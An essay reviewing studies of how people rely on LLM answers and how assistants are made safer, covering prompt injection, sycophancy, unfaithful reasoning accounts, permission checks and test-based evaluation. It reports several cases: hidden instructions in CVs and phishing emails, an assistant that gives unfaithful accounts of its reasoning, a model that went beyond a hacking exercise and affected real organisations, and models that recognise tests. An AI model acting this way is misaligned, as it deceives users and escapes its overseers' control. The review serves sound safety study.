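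Lower reliance can still be worthwhile. The warning kept people from accepting six errors but led them to reject 24 right answers, so it does more good than harm if accepting an error is more than four times as harmful as rejecting a right answer. That is easily true for a drug dose but probably not for a soup recipe. The threshold rises as models improve. If the chatbot were right 99% of the time, the same general caution would lead people to reject 99 right answers for every error they avoided. Doubting a right answer does less harm if people check it instead of discarding it.

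### Warnings and obstacles

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three ways of making people more careful. They had 400 people in the United States answer two hard logic questions from the law school entrance test and estimate how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. Participants first answered alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers mixed good advice with bad.

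One group saw plain advice, and another saw the same advice with a disclaimer reminding them to verify it. For a third group, the researchers highlighted words to which the model had given a low probability. The last group saw the reasoning without the final answer, which they had to work out themselves. The table covers only cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer. For the jars, any move towards the advice counts as following it.

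| Share who followed the advice | Logic, good advice | Logic, bad advice | Jars, good advice | Jars, bad advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% | 91% | 85% |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 91% | 78% |
| Unlikely words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 93% | 77% |
| Final answer left out | 58% | 37% | 67% | 57% |

On the jar task, leaving out the final answer had almost the same effect as the warning in the invented example. People followed much less advice, whether it was good or bad. If half of the advice were good, the share of appropriate decisions would rise only from 53% to 55%. Some people may have decided that the last step of arithmetic was not worth the effort.

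Only the disclaimer, and only on the logic questions, significantly improved the ratio of good advice followed to bad advice followed (p = 0.04). This is a little surprising, since it was the simplest of the three measures. But Bo and colleagues report twelve such comparisons across the two tasks, so one result at that level could easily be due to chance. The disclaimer also appeared only a few times in a session of about ten minutes, and they warn that people can learn to ignore a warning that is always there, which is known as alarm fatigue.

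The highlighting also gives users some information from inside the model. To interpret it, they need to know that it marks unlikely words, which are not always doubtful claims. A model may split its probability between "large" and "big" but give a false date a high probability. The researchers explained what the colours meant (uncertain or slightly uncertain) but not how they had measured uncertainty. People might have used the highlighting better with that explanation, though nobody tested this.

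People also didn't notice their mistakes. On the logic questions, their confidence rose more after they wrongly followed or wrongly ignored the advice than after they made the right choice.

In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed research on how people deal with false AI answers. They found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they considered. In one experiment they describe, telling medical students that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how far the students followed its diagnostic advice.

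Telling people where a particular system tends to fail looks more promising. Blanchard and colleagues cite work by Cabrera and colleagues in which descriptions of a system's failures helped people find errors and rely on the AI more appropriately in three domains. These descriptions give users a functional model without explaining the mechanism. Unlike a general warning, they also let users know which outputs to doubt.

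### Learning what to ask and when to ask again

A short lesson can do something similar. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues (2025) address the problem of people asking ChatGPT health questions that would normally need a clinician. They analysed responses from 592 Australian adults who had used ChatGPT but had no university education. One group watched an animation about asking ChatGPT health questions, another saw the material as images, and a third saw neither. Everyone then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to use ChatGPT in seven situations.

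For riskier questions, such as what a blood test result meant or whether to see a doctor about a symptom, the average rating was 3.12 without a lesson, 2.69 with the images and 2.42 with the animation. For safer questions, such as learning about a health condition, it was about 3.9 in all three groups. The animation roughly doubled the gap between safer and riskier questions, from 0.8 to 1.5 points. Because ratings for safer questions stayed about the same, the lower ratings for riskier questions do not appear to reflect a general loss of trust.

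This is a better pattern than most warnings have produced, but it is based on what people said they would do, and people often don't do what they intend. The test also used the researchers' own division of questions into safer and riskier ones. Someone who learns to avoid a whole category of questions misses the good answers in it, and is no better at judging the answers they do get.

Ayre and colleagues describe the content as foundational knowledge about ChatGPT combined with skills for weighing its risks and benefits. People's knowledge of the system and its limitations improved from 3.1 to 4.1 out of 5 with the animation. But a person can follow the advice by recognising the type of question, without an explanation of how the system produces text. The trial can't separate the effects of the knowledge and the skills.

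The lesson in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) covered more of the mechanism. In a two-hour workshop at a French middle school, students aged about 13 to 15 learned how LLMs generate text, why they can be wrong, and why a fluent answer may not be a good one. They then practised with a given goal and a first attempt at a prompt (the request typed into the chatbot). They predicted whether the prompt would get a satisfactory answer, tried it, judged the result, and rewrote the prompt or asked a further question if necessary.

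Two days later, 76 of these students and 40 who had not attended the workshop solved six science problems with a chatbot's help. Each problem came with a suggested prompt. The students didn't know that half of the prompts left out information the chatbot needed.

| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a good prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Accepted a vague prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Asked a further question after accepting a vague prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
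| Average score, out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

In the first two rows, students who attended the workshop appear better at recognising vague prompts, but they may just have been more willing to reject prompts of either kind. Their sensitivity to the difference between good and vague prompts, calculated as above, was 0.53, compared with 0.28 for the other students, and a difference of that size could be due to chance (p = 0.15). The rise in further questions is much clearer. Students from the workshop also judged more accurately whether the chatbot's answers were correct.

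Practice also seems to have mattered when students rewrote prompts. Students who had not attended the workshop scored about four points lower on average when they replaced a good prompt with their own than when they kept it. Those who had attended showed no such drop. Telling people to write their own prompts may therefore do harm if they don't know what information the chatbot needs.

The comparison has weaknesses. Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes to groups according to the timetable, so one group may have been better at science to begin with. They also left out 27 students who attended the workshop but missed the test. The results don't show what students remembered a month later.

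Still, this workshop changed behaviour more clearly than the text about ChatGPT that Puppart and Aru gave to Estonian students. The French students had practised rather than only read. The tests also differed, which may matter more. The Estonian students could only accept or reject a recommendation, while the French students could respond to a poor answer in ways the workshop had taught them. Because the workshop taught the mechanism and the habits together, nobody knows whether the habits alone would have worked as well.

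### Explanations and sources attached to an answer

Developers can also try to help users when they are making a decision by attaching an explanation to each answer. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) distinguishes three qualities of explanations. An explanation is plausible if it makes sense to people, faithful if it reflects the model's actual computation, and useful if it helps people do what they are trying to do. A plausible but unfaithful explanation can give people unwarranted confidence.

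In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested ordinary explanations, the supporting details that chatbots add without being asked. They gave 308 American adults hard factual questions with two possible answers each, and showed them responses from a fictitious LLM. Half of the responses were wrong, and each came with an explanation, links to three sources, both or neither.

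| | Answer only | Explanation | Sources | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with right answers | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Agreed with wrong answers | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Participants' own accuracy | 44.5% | 47.7% | 52.6% | 51.5% |

People given only an answer did worse than chance because the researchers had picked questions that most people in a pilot got wrong. Explanations made people agree with the answer more often, whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them agree more often with right answers and less often with wrong ones.

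However, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a link to a source. People were right 60% of the time on questions where they clicked, compared with 49% where links were available and they didn't. Part of that difference may be that careful people click more. Others treated the presence of links as a sign of quality, and 29 wrote that they had rejected answers because they came without sources. This shortcut was fairly safe in the study because all the links led to real and relevant pages, but it would be a bad one with a chatbot that invents references.

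Contradictions in an explanation can also help people notice that an answer is wrong. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. For example, one included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its population figures, 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, put the share at about half. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation was inconsistent and 83.3% when it was consistent. Only three questions had inconsistent explanations, so differences between the questions may account for some of the gap.

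If few people follow links, one remedy is to put the evidence in front of them. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment, part of Sun's thesis, in which 208 people decided whether to use an AI's verdict on each of eight claims or do more research. Two documents on which the AI had based each verdict were one click away in the same window. This time, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim.

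One group read reasons for the model's verdict, another read which passages in the documents had made the model more or less certain, and a third saw only the verdict and a percentage for the model's certainty. People followed the verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% when it was wrong, and the type of explanation made no significant difference to either figure. The explanations of uncertainty came closest to describing what had happened inside the model, but some people found them contradictory and confusing.

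Warren and colleagues credit the documents with helping people judge the AI. That is plausible, and people said they used the documents more than anything else. But every group had them, so the experiment can't show how much worse people would have done without them. Explanations may also have a drawback, because people may rely on them instead of checking. Among people who had no real explanation, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two groups.

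The wider evidence also gives little sign that explanations help. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 that measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. Neither explanations from the AI nor displays of its confidence made a significant difference to how well the combination did. However, this result comes from comparing experiments that differed in many other ways, and few of them can have involved anything like today's assistants. It is a reason to doubt that explanations help in general, but a particular kind may still help with a particular task.

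### Advice on writing prompts

Many courses for office workers teach prompting. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested how teaching it affected consultants at Boston Consulting Group. In one part of the experiment, 373 consultants worked on a business problem involving company data and interviews. The researchers chose the problem because it looked like ordinary consulting work but was beyond GPT-4, the best model available to them in June 2023. Some had no AI, some had GPT-4, and some had GPT-4 and an overview of how to write prompts.

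| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and prompting overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Score for coherence | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

The consultants given the prompting overview worked fastest, wrote the most coherent answers and were wrong most often. The difference in error rate between the two GPT-4 groups is only suggestive (a standard test on these figures gives p ≈ 0.07), but there is no sign that the overview reduced errors. On a separate set of tasks that GPT-4 could do well, the group with the overview produced slightly better work than the group with GPT-4 alone.

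Prompting advice teaches people to get more out of a system, which is a different skill from recognising when not to use it. Chen and colleagues' video on how LLMs generate text made its viewers more confident, and prompting advice may have the same effect.

Some popular tips suggest checking an answer within the chat, such as by asking the chatbot whether it is sure or by repeating the question. Kim and colleagues note that, in many studies, LLMs often changed their answers when people challenged them, reworded the question or simply repeated it. A changed answer is therefore a reason to look further, but it doesn't show which version was right. If the answer stays the same, that is only weak evidence that it is correct, because the same model produced it both times.

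Rules like these also go out of date at different rates. "Don't give this kind of problem to GPT-4" was good advice for the consultants in 2023, but it isn't much of a guide to the models they can use now. Ayre and colleagues wrote their health messages for ChatGPT as it was between November 2023 and May 2024, and they point out that it has since become able to draw on real sources.

However, the old caution may still apply to a better model. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study of medical questions in which members of the public using advanced LLMs did worse than the same models alone, and no better than people using their ordinary resources. So testing the new model by itself may not be enough to justify dropping a rule about how people should use it.

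The advice to open a source and check whether it supports the claim should last much longer, because it doesn't depend on what the model is good at. But people may follow it less as they find fewer errors, which is also the problem with a permanent disclaimer.

### Does knowing the subject protect people?

In the experiments with logic questions and obscure facts, people had to judge answers to questions they mostly couldn't answer themselves. Someone who knows the subject can also use that knowledge to detect errors. The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled suggest that such knowledge matters a great deal. The combination of person and AI usually did better than either alone when people outperformed the AI, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people.

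One set of experiments they describe used the same design and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

| | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

People who were good at identifying birds seem to have known when to overrule the AI. With hotel reviews, they were barely better than chance, and their corrections did more harm than good. They would have been 73% accurate if they had accepted every AI verdict. This is a problem for rules that tell people to use their own judgement, because as models improve, people will be less accurate than the AI on more tasks.

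Even expertise gives only partial protection against an AI system's errors. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The system was simulated, so the researchers could choose which suggestions would be wrong. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

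| Mammograms rated correctly | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made little difference when the AI's suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the least experienced. This means they were better at telling correct suggestions from wrong ones, not just less reliant on the AI. But even they got more than half of those cases wrong.

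It is unclear how much of this the AI caused. As Diagnostic Imaging notes, the researchers didn't compare these results with the same radiologists working without AI, and the cases with wrong suggestions may have been harder to read. A real system would also have to be very poor to be wrong on 30% of cases. However, AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes another experiment with a similar result. When the AI missed a cancer, the share of cancers that readers caught fell from 71% to 39%, and they spent less time looking at the part of the image where the cancer was.

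According to the Radiological Society of North America, Dratsch suggested several ways to reduce this bias, including showing users how probable each output is, making them feel accountable for their decisions, and teaching them how the system reasons. The experiment didn't test any of these. Teaching users how the system reasons may not help much, because Qazi and colleagues found that wrong advice misled even doctors who had taken a course on AI.

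Breast cancer screening can still work better with AI than without it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a Swedish trial of more than 105,000 women in which screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard method, where two radiologists read each mammogram. AI support also cut the reading workload by 44%. The radiologists may well have followed some wrong suggestions, but screening with AI found more cancers overall.

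Results for open-ended diagnosis are less reassuring. In a trial that Sánchez also reviews, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on written cases and doctors without it scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors gained almost nothing from GPT-4, even though they knew their subject and it was usually right.

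## Which facts about the inside change what a user should do?

Lessons on LLMs often cover far more than people need in order to decide what to type, what to check or what to let an agent do. A shorter lesson could teach only the facts that change one of those decisions. Six seem to be good candidates:

| Fact | What it leads to | Rule of use |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and outside text reach the model as one stream | Text in an email or web page can steer an assistant | Don't combine private data, outside text and a way to send information out |
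| Training rewards answers that people approve of | The assistant tends to agree with the user | Ask without revealing the answer you hope for |
| A model's account of its reasoning is generated text too | Convincing descriptions of steps that never happened | Check the answer, not the story behind it |
| Ability is uneven and changes between versions | Failures on tasks that look easy | Test it on cases you can check, and again after an update |
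| The software picks each token by probability | The same request can turn out differently | Don't rely on one successful trial |
| The company may store and reuse conversations | Private details outlast the chat | Leave out what you wouldn't want others to read |

Each fact is worth teaching if it helps in cases that its rule misses.

### Outside text can act as an instruction

When an assistant summarises a web page, the page becomes part of the same text as the user's request. Whoever wrote the page can therefore include instructions for the assistant, a technique called prompt injection. Human readers may not see these instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025) gives the example of a recruiter who uses an LLM to score CVs, one of which contains a hidden instruction to approve the candidate.

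Programmers can solve a similar problem in databases by separating outside text from commands, so that the database never runs the text. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks prompt injection may never have such a fix, because LLMs don't inherently distinguish instructions from data. Developers can train a model to prioritize the user's instructions, but this only makes attacks less likely to work. According to The Decoder, OpenAI offers no guarantees either and expects the problem to take years of work. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda has already found phishing emails designed to manipulate both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant.

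Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI advises users to give agents specific instructions instead of vague ones like "take whatever action is needed", because wide latitude makes it easier for hidden content to influence the agent. The advice is easy to follow and probably helps, but it doesn't limit what an agent can do if an attack succeeds.

### An assistant that reads email

Suppose someone lets an assistant read their email, browse the web and send messages. Anyone who knows their email address can add text to what the model reads. Because the model can't reliably distinguish that text from the owner's requests, the owner should assume a stranger might be able to direct the assistant. How much harm the stranger could do depends on the assistant's permissions, regardless of what the owner asked it to do.

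Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three things that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker could have written, and a way to send information out. This assistant has all three. Removing any one of them prevents this kind of theft, so the owner can divide up the work:

| Job | Private data | Text from outsiders | Way to send information out |
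|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise the inbox | Yes | Yes | No: browsing and sending are off |
| Research a trip | No: no mailbox, and logged out of websites | Yes | Yes |
| Send a message the owner has dictated | Yes | No: the inbox and the web are off | Yes |

The assistant that summarises the inbox should also be unable to delete anything, because hidden text could make the assistant do damage without sending any information out. Even with these limits, hidden text could make the summary misleading.

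A user who instead memorises a simpler rule, such as "don't let the assistant read email from strangers", would let it read an outside firm's report if a trusted colleague forwarded it. The user knows the sender, but the report's text enters the same stream as everything else, so what matters is who wrote it.

The advice "Disconnect your mailbox before browsing" can also fail. In July 2026, Willison described how a researcher got Claude's ordinary chat to leak a user's name, home city and employer to a website. Claude had access to that kind of information through its memory of earlier conversations, so disconnecting a mailbox would not have removed it. Anthropic has since fixed the flaw. To foresee this danger, a user would have needed to know that memory adds private details to the text the model reads, and that opening a web page sends information to whoever runs the site. Both facts are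 about how the system's parts connect, the same kind of knowledge that helped people operate Kieras's phaser panel. It would be worth testing whether people who learn these facts choose safer permissions.

A filter that catches most attacks can still fail against repeated attempts. Willison distrusts products that claim to stop 95% of attacks. If each of 20 hostile emails had an independent 5% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one getting through would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

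### Approval and agreement

If the people who judge answers during training tend to prefer ones that agree with them, the model will learn to agree with users even when they are wrong, a behavior called sycophancy.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) compared the effects of sycophantic and less sycophantic models on people in conflict with someone else. The sycophantic model's responses were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view, and they made people less willing to repair the conflict. Yet people rated these responses more highly, trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again. So people can't judge such advice by how good it feels, and training models on ratings like these would make the problem worse.

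The rule of not revealing the answer one hopes for works well for factual questions. "Which contract is cheaper over three years?" is better than "Contract A is cheaper, isn't it?" The rule is harder to follow when asking about a quarrel, because almost any first-person account reveals whose side the writer is on. Someone who knows why chatbots tend to agree could describe the quarrel as an outsider would, or write as though they were the other person, and see whether the advice changes. That seems sensible, but knowing about the problem may not be enough to resist flattery. The paper concludes that anyone can be susceptible, not just people who know little about technology.

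### What a model's account of its reasoning is worth

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced some of the computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) summarises one of their examples, in which the model added 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the size of the answer, while another computed its last digit, 5. Together they gave 95. But when asked how it got the answer, Claude described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing it.

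The explanation doesn't describe what the model did, but it is a correct way to add 36 and 59, so a user could still check the sum with it. On a harder problem, finding the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes claimed to have done a calculation that the researchers found no trace of. Their method captures only a fraction of the computation, so this doesn't quite prove that no calculation took place. When the user supplied a hint about the answer, Claude sometimes worked backwards to find steps that led to it. Asking for the reasoning is therefore a poor way to find out whether a chatbot is merely agreeing with the user.

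In most of these cases, users should check the answer itself rather than rely on the assistant's explanation of how it reached it. Knowing the reason for this rule helps them see which parts of the explanation they can still use. A step in a proof is useful if it follows from the previous one, however the assistant produced it. But if an assistant reports that it has read a whole contract, the user needs separate evidence, such as a log of the files it opened.

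### Uneven ability and varying answers

Someone who believed Claude's account of its addition might expect it to add a column of numbers as reliably as it adds two, since carrying works for both. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) found in *The Lookahead Limitation* that the LLMs they studied did fairly well with two numbers but failed with several. The models looked only one digit ahead to decide what to carry, which often isn't enough for more than two numbers. This describes models from 2025, and an assistant that can run code doesn't need to add this way.

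No one could have worked out this weakness just from knowing that LLMs predict tokens. A user who follows the rule to test an assistant on cases with known answers, and again after an update, will therefore do at least as well here as one who knows the general fact that its abilities are uneven.

One test is rarely enough, though, because the software picks tokens by probability. An agent that mishandles a task one time in ten has a 90% chance of passing a single trial and about a 35% chance of passing ten in a row (0.9¹⁰). People can follow a rule to repeat the test without knowing about sampling. Knowing about it is more useful later, when an agent that has worked all month does something odd. Someone who knows that results vary won't assume that a setting must have changed, or treat a month without trouble as proof that the agent is safe.

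### What a chatbot keeps

What someone types can end up in at least three places: the company's records, saved notes that the software can use in later conversations (usually called memory), and, if the company trains on it, the weights of a future model. Deleting a chat or opting out of training affects these places differently, and many users misunderstand what happens.

Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues (2025), in *Hoovered up as a data point*, surveyed 211 people in the UK who used chatbots at least monthly. Of these, 36% thought that opting out of training would also remove what a model had already learned from their data, and about 43% expected that deleting their chats would do so within days. But it is hard to remove particular information from a trained model.

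Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 users for *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*. Some wrongly thought memory lasted only as long as one chat window, which may lead people to reveal too much. Others mistook memory for training the model on their conversations, which can make people fear that other users will see their private details.

Few users choose what goes into memory. In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, Zaman and Hoque (2026) examined ChatGPT histories donated by users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Of 7,051 memory entries, 95% were saved without a request to remember something, and 41% contained what the researchers classed as health-related information. Most of these "health" entries were details such as age or occupation, and the researchers rated 82% of all entries as posing no privacy risk. But some entries recorded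 serious matters, such as treatment for addiction.

Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, compared the policies of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek in February 2026. All five services trained on consumers' chats by default and allowed staff or contractors to read some of them. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) had found the same default at six developers, some of which offered no way to opt out. On at least two of the services Christakis examined, rating an answer thumbs-up or thumbs-down overrode the user's opt-out for the whole conversation. A user who knows only to switch off training could easily undo that choice by rating an answer.

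The rule to leave out whatever you wouldn't want others to read works whatever the company does with the text. But people who follow it strictly can't get help with a medical or family problem that depends on private details. If they know where the text goes, they can choose more precisely, such as by turning memory off for that conversation or removing names but keeping the symptoms.

People who know about a setting don't always use it. In Malki's survey, only 7% of people had opted out of training, and most of those who knew they could opt out hadn't. This may not be a mistake, since 74% were only slightly concerned about training or not concerned at all. Reminders shown as people type may affect behavior more. In *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026), several people who used a chatbot with a privacy panel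 said they had become more careful about what they submitted. *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026) found that such a panel got students thinking about what to disclose, but some still assumed that sharing partial or public information carried little risk. The panels seem to have made people more cautious without fully correcting their understanding of the system.

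### Asking permission for every action

A common rule for agents is that the user must approve each action. Anyone can follow it, because the agent pauses, shows its next action and waits for a yes or no. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, worked this way by default until August 2026.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of the agent's permission requests. Most of these were probably for harmless commands, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers do coding work with the agent, and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked it 13.6% of the time. An automated check that judges each action with a classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

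| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Automated check allowed it | 6 | 110 |

If the testers and the automated check had both reviewed every command, they would have caught 943 of the 1,053 dangerous ones, only six more than the check caught alone. The testers also got worse as a session went on, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

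The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a programmer with files to lose. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in agents that run without interruption. Willison accepts that the check is better than constant requests for approval, but he notes that it missed 11% of the commands and wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results. Many real users had also stopped reviewing actions, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests switched off.

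People seem to pay more attention when asked about the whole task. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. They may often be rejecting plans they don't want rather than dangerous ones, but they are at least reading them. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent asks for confirmation only before sensitive steps such as a purchase, which should also make each request harder to ignore.

The automated check now replaces most approval requests in Claude Code. It allows safe actions and blocks risky ones, and after a block the agent tries another approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it would make the check the default in most Claude apps, although it had still advised people to review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems. Anthropic's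 *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes another option, a sandbox that isolates the agent's tools to limit the damage they can do. The sandbox is safe, but someone has to configure it for each new capability.

### Can the product carry the burden instead?

In June 2025 Willison told users that they needed to understand the danger of combining tools because vendors would not protect them. A few months later, writing about OpenAI's web browser, Willison called such security decisions an unfair burden on almost any user. Both claims can be right, since users may have to protect themselves from a risk that the product should have removed.

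Better design could make the email assistant safer. David C recommends a principle from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when an LLM processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. Under this rule, the assistant could do only what a stranger could do while it was reading that stranger's message. If the software tracked who wrote what, the rule would also cover the forwarded report, and the owner would not need to notice the problem. The designers would have to understand the single-stream fact, but their work would protect every user.

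Some products now have limits of this kind. ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, which became available to personal accounts in June 2026, restricts the network requests that could carry data to an attacker. OpenAI's security chief has said it isn't meant for everyone. It is optional and makes the assistant less useful, so people still have to know enough to decide whether they need it.

Outsiders can also find it difficult to judge how much protection a product provides. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to try 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models running with the automated check, while 5.8% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with a similar check. Even without the check, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was 0.09%. The single-stream fact shows what could go wrong, but how often it does depends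 heavily on the model and the software around it. The comparison may be out of date, because OpenAI released a new version of its check shortly before Anthropic published the results.

Developers can't fully protect users who connect tools from several companies, because no single company controls the combination. These users still need to know the rule about combining private data, outside text and a way to send data out, and preferably the reason for it.

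Developers and users also don't always want the same thing. Neither wants an attacker to steal the user's email, but a company may want to keep conversations for training, and it may gain from a flattering assistant if people trust it more and come back more often. Christakis argues that warning people not to share private details, while the product invites them to do so, risks shifting responsibility onto users, which seems right. Christakis proposes a "Sealed Mode" for sensitive subjects, with no training or advertising, strict limits on storage and as little human review as possible. But a company that benefits from the data has little reason to offer this mode unless customers or regulators demand it. Until then, users have more need to know what happens to their conversations, and why an assistant might agree with them, than to know about dangers that the developer also wants to prevent.

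## What can experts establish by testing a model from outside?

A tax adviser may be able to test a chatbot well enough on fifty old cases, but expert assessors judge models that millions of people may use, so even very rare failures matter. They rely heavily on behavioural evaluation, which means judging a model by its outputs on chosen tests without examining its internals.

### From a feared failure to a number

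In an evaluation, assessors first decide what they want to rule out, such as a model helping people make weapons or breaking into computers without permission. They run the model on tasks that would reveal the problem, often several times because its answers vary. A program, another model or experts then score the outputs. The assessors compare the result with a threshold, above which the developer is supposed to add safeguards or withhold the model.

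Anthropic's tests for biological and chemical risk follow this pattern. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 distinguishes a lower threshold, for models that could help make known kinds of weapons, from a higher one for novel weapons. To see whether Claude Mythos 5.2 had reached the higher threshold, Anthropic had people use the model to work on research problems, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare earths. According to passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. But graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model.

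Anthropic decided that the model had not reached the higher threshold. Mowshowitz agrees, but wants to know what score would have changed the decision. Without that score, outsiders can see that the model has improved but not how close it is to the threshold.

A numerical threshold doesn't always settle the matter either. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. In September 2026 the company reported that its internal measures did not show a sustained doubling of the pace due to AI. The independent evaluation group METR had access to extensive non-public data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Mowshowitz cites a METR estimate that AI was speeding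 up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Assessors still have to use their judgement because the estimate is so uncertain and so close to two.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose that a model fails in a proportion p of cases. If the tests are independent, the chance that it passes n of them in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that would make such a clean run only 5% likely:

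(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the bound is 0.1%. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the tests can't rule out 0.1%, which would mean about 1,000 failures in a million uses.

| Tests, all passed | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a million uses |
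|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The last row isn't feasible for most serious tests of agents, because each test can take hours and an expert has to read the results.

Experts need far fewer tests to establish that something is wrong. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model had internet access and that in nine of the 43 runs it went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. That is 21% of runs, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 35%. The range is wide, but even its low end is alarming. After incidents of this kind in cybersecurity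 tests, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions) from "very low" to "low".

The formula also assumes that the tests are independent, which is often untrue. Claude withstood 720 prompt-injection attempts in the Trajectory Labs tests, which would put an upper bound of about 0.4% on the attack success rate if the attempts were independent. But they were 72 scenarios, each repeated ten times. If an attack's success depends mainly on the scenario, the repeats add little information, and the bound is closer to 3/72, or about 4%.

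Above all, the tests have to resemble real use. An average can hide weak areas, as it did for the specialist who asked rare questions more often. A bound on the failure rate under randomly chosen attacks also offers little reassurance about an attacker who keeps looking for an attack that works.

### When the model recognises the test

In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars could detect an emissions test and reduce pollution while the test lasted. The laboratory measurements were accurate, but they did not reliably show how much the cars polluted on the road. Engineers wrote that software deliberately, but an LLM can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, because its training data includes a great deal of writing about AI testing and because developers test and grade it constantly.

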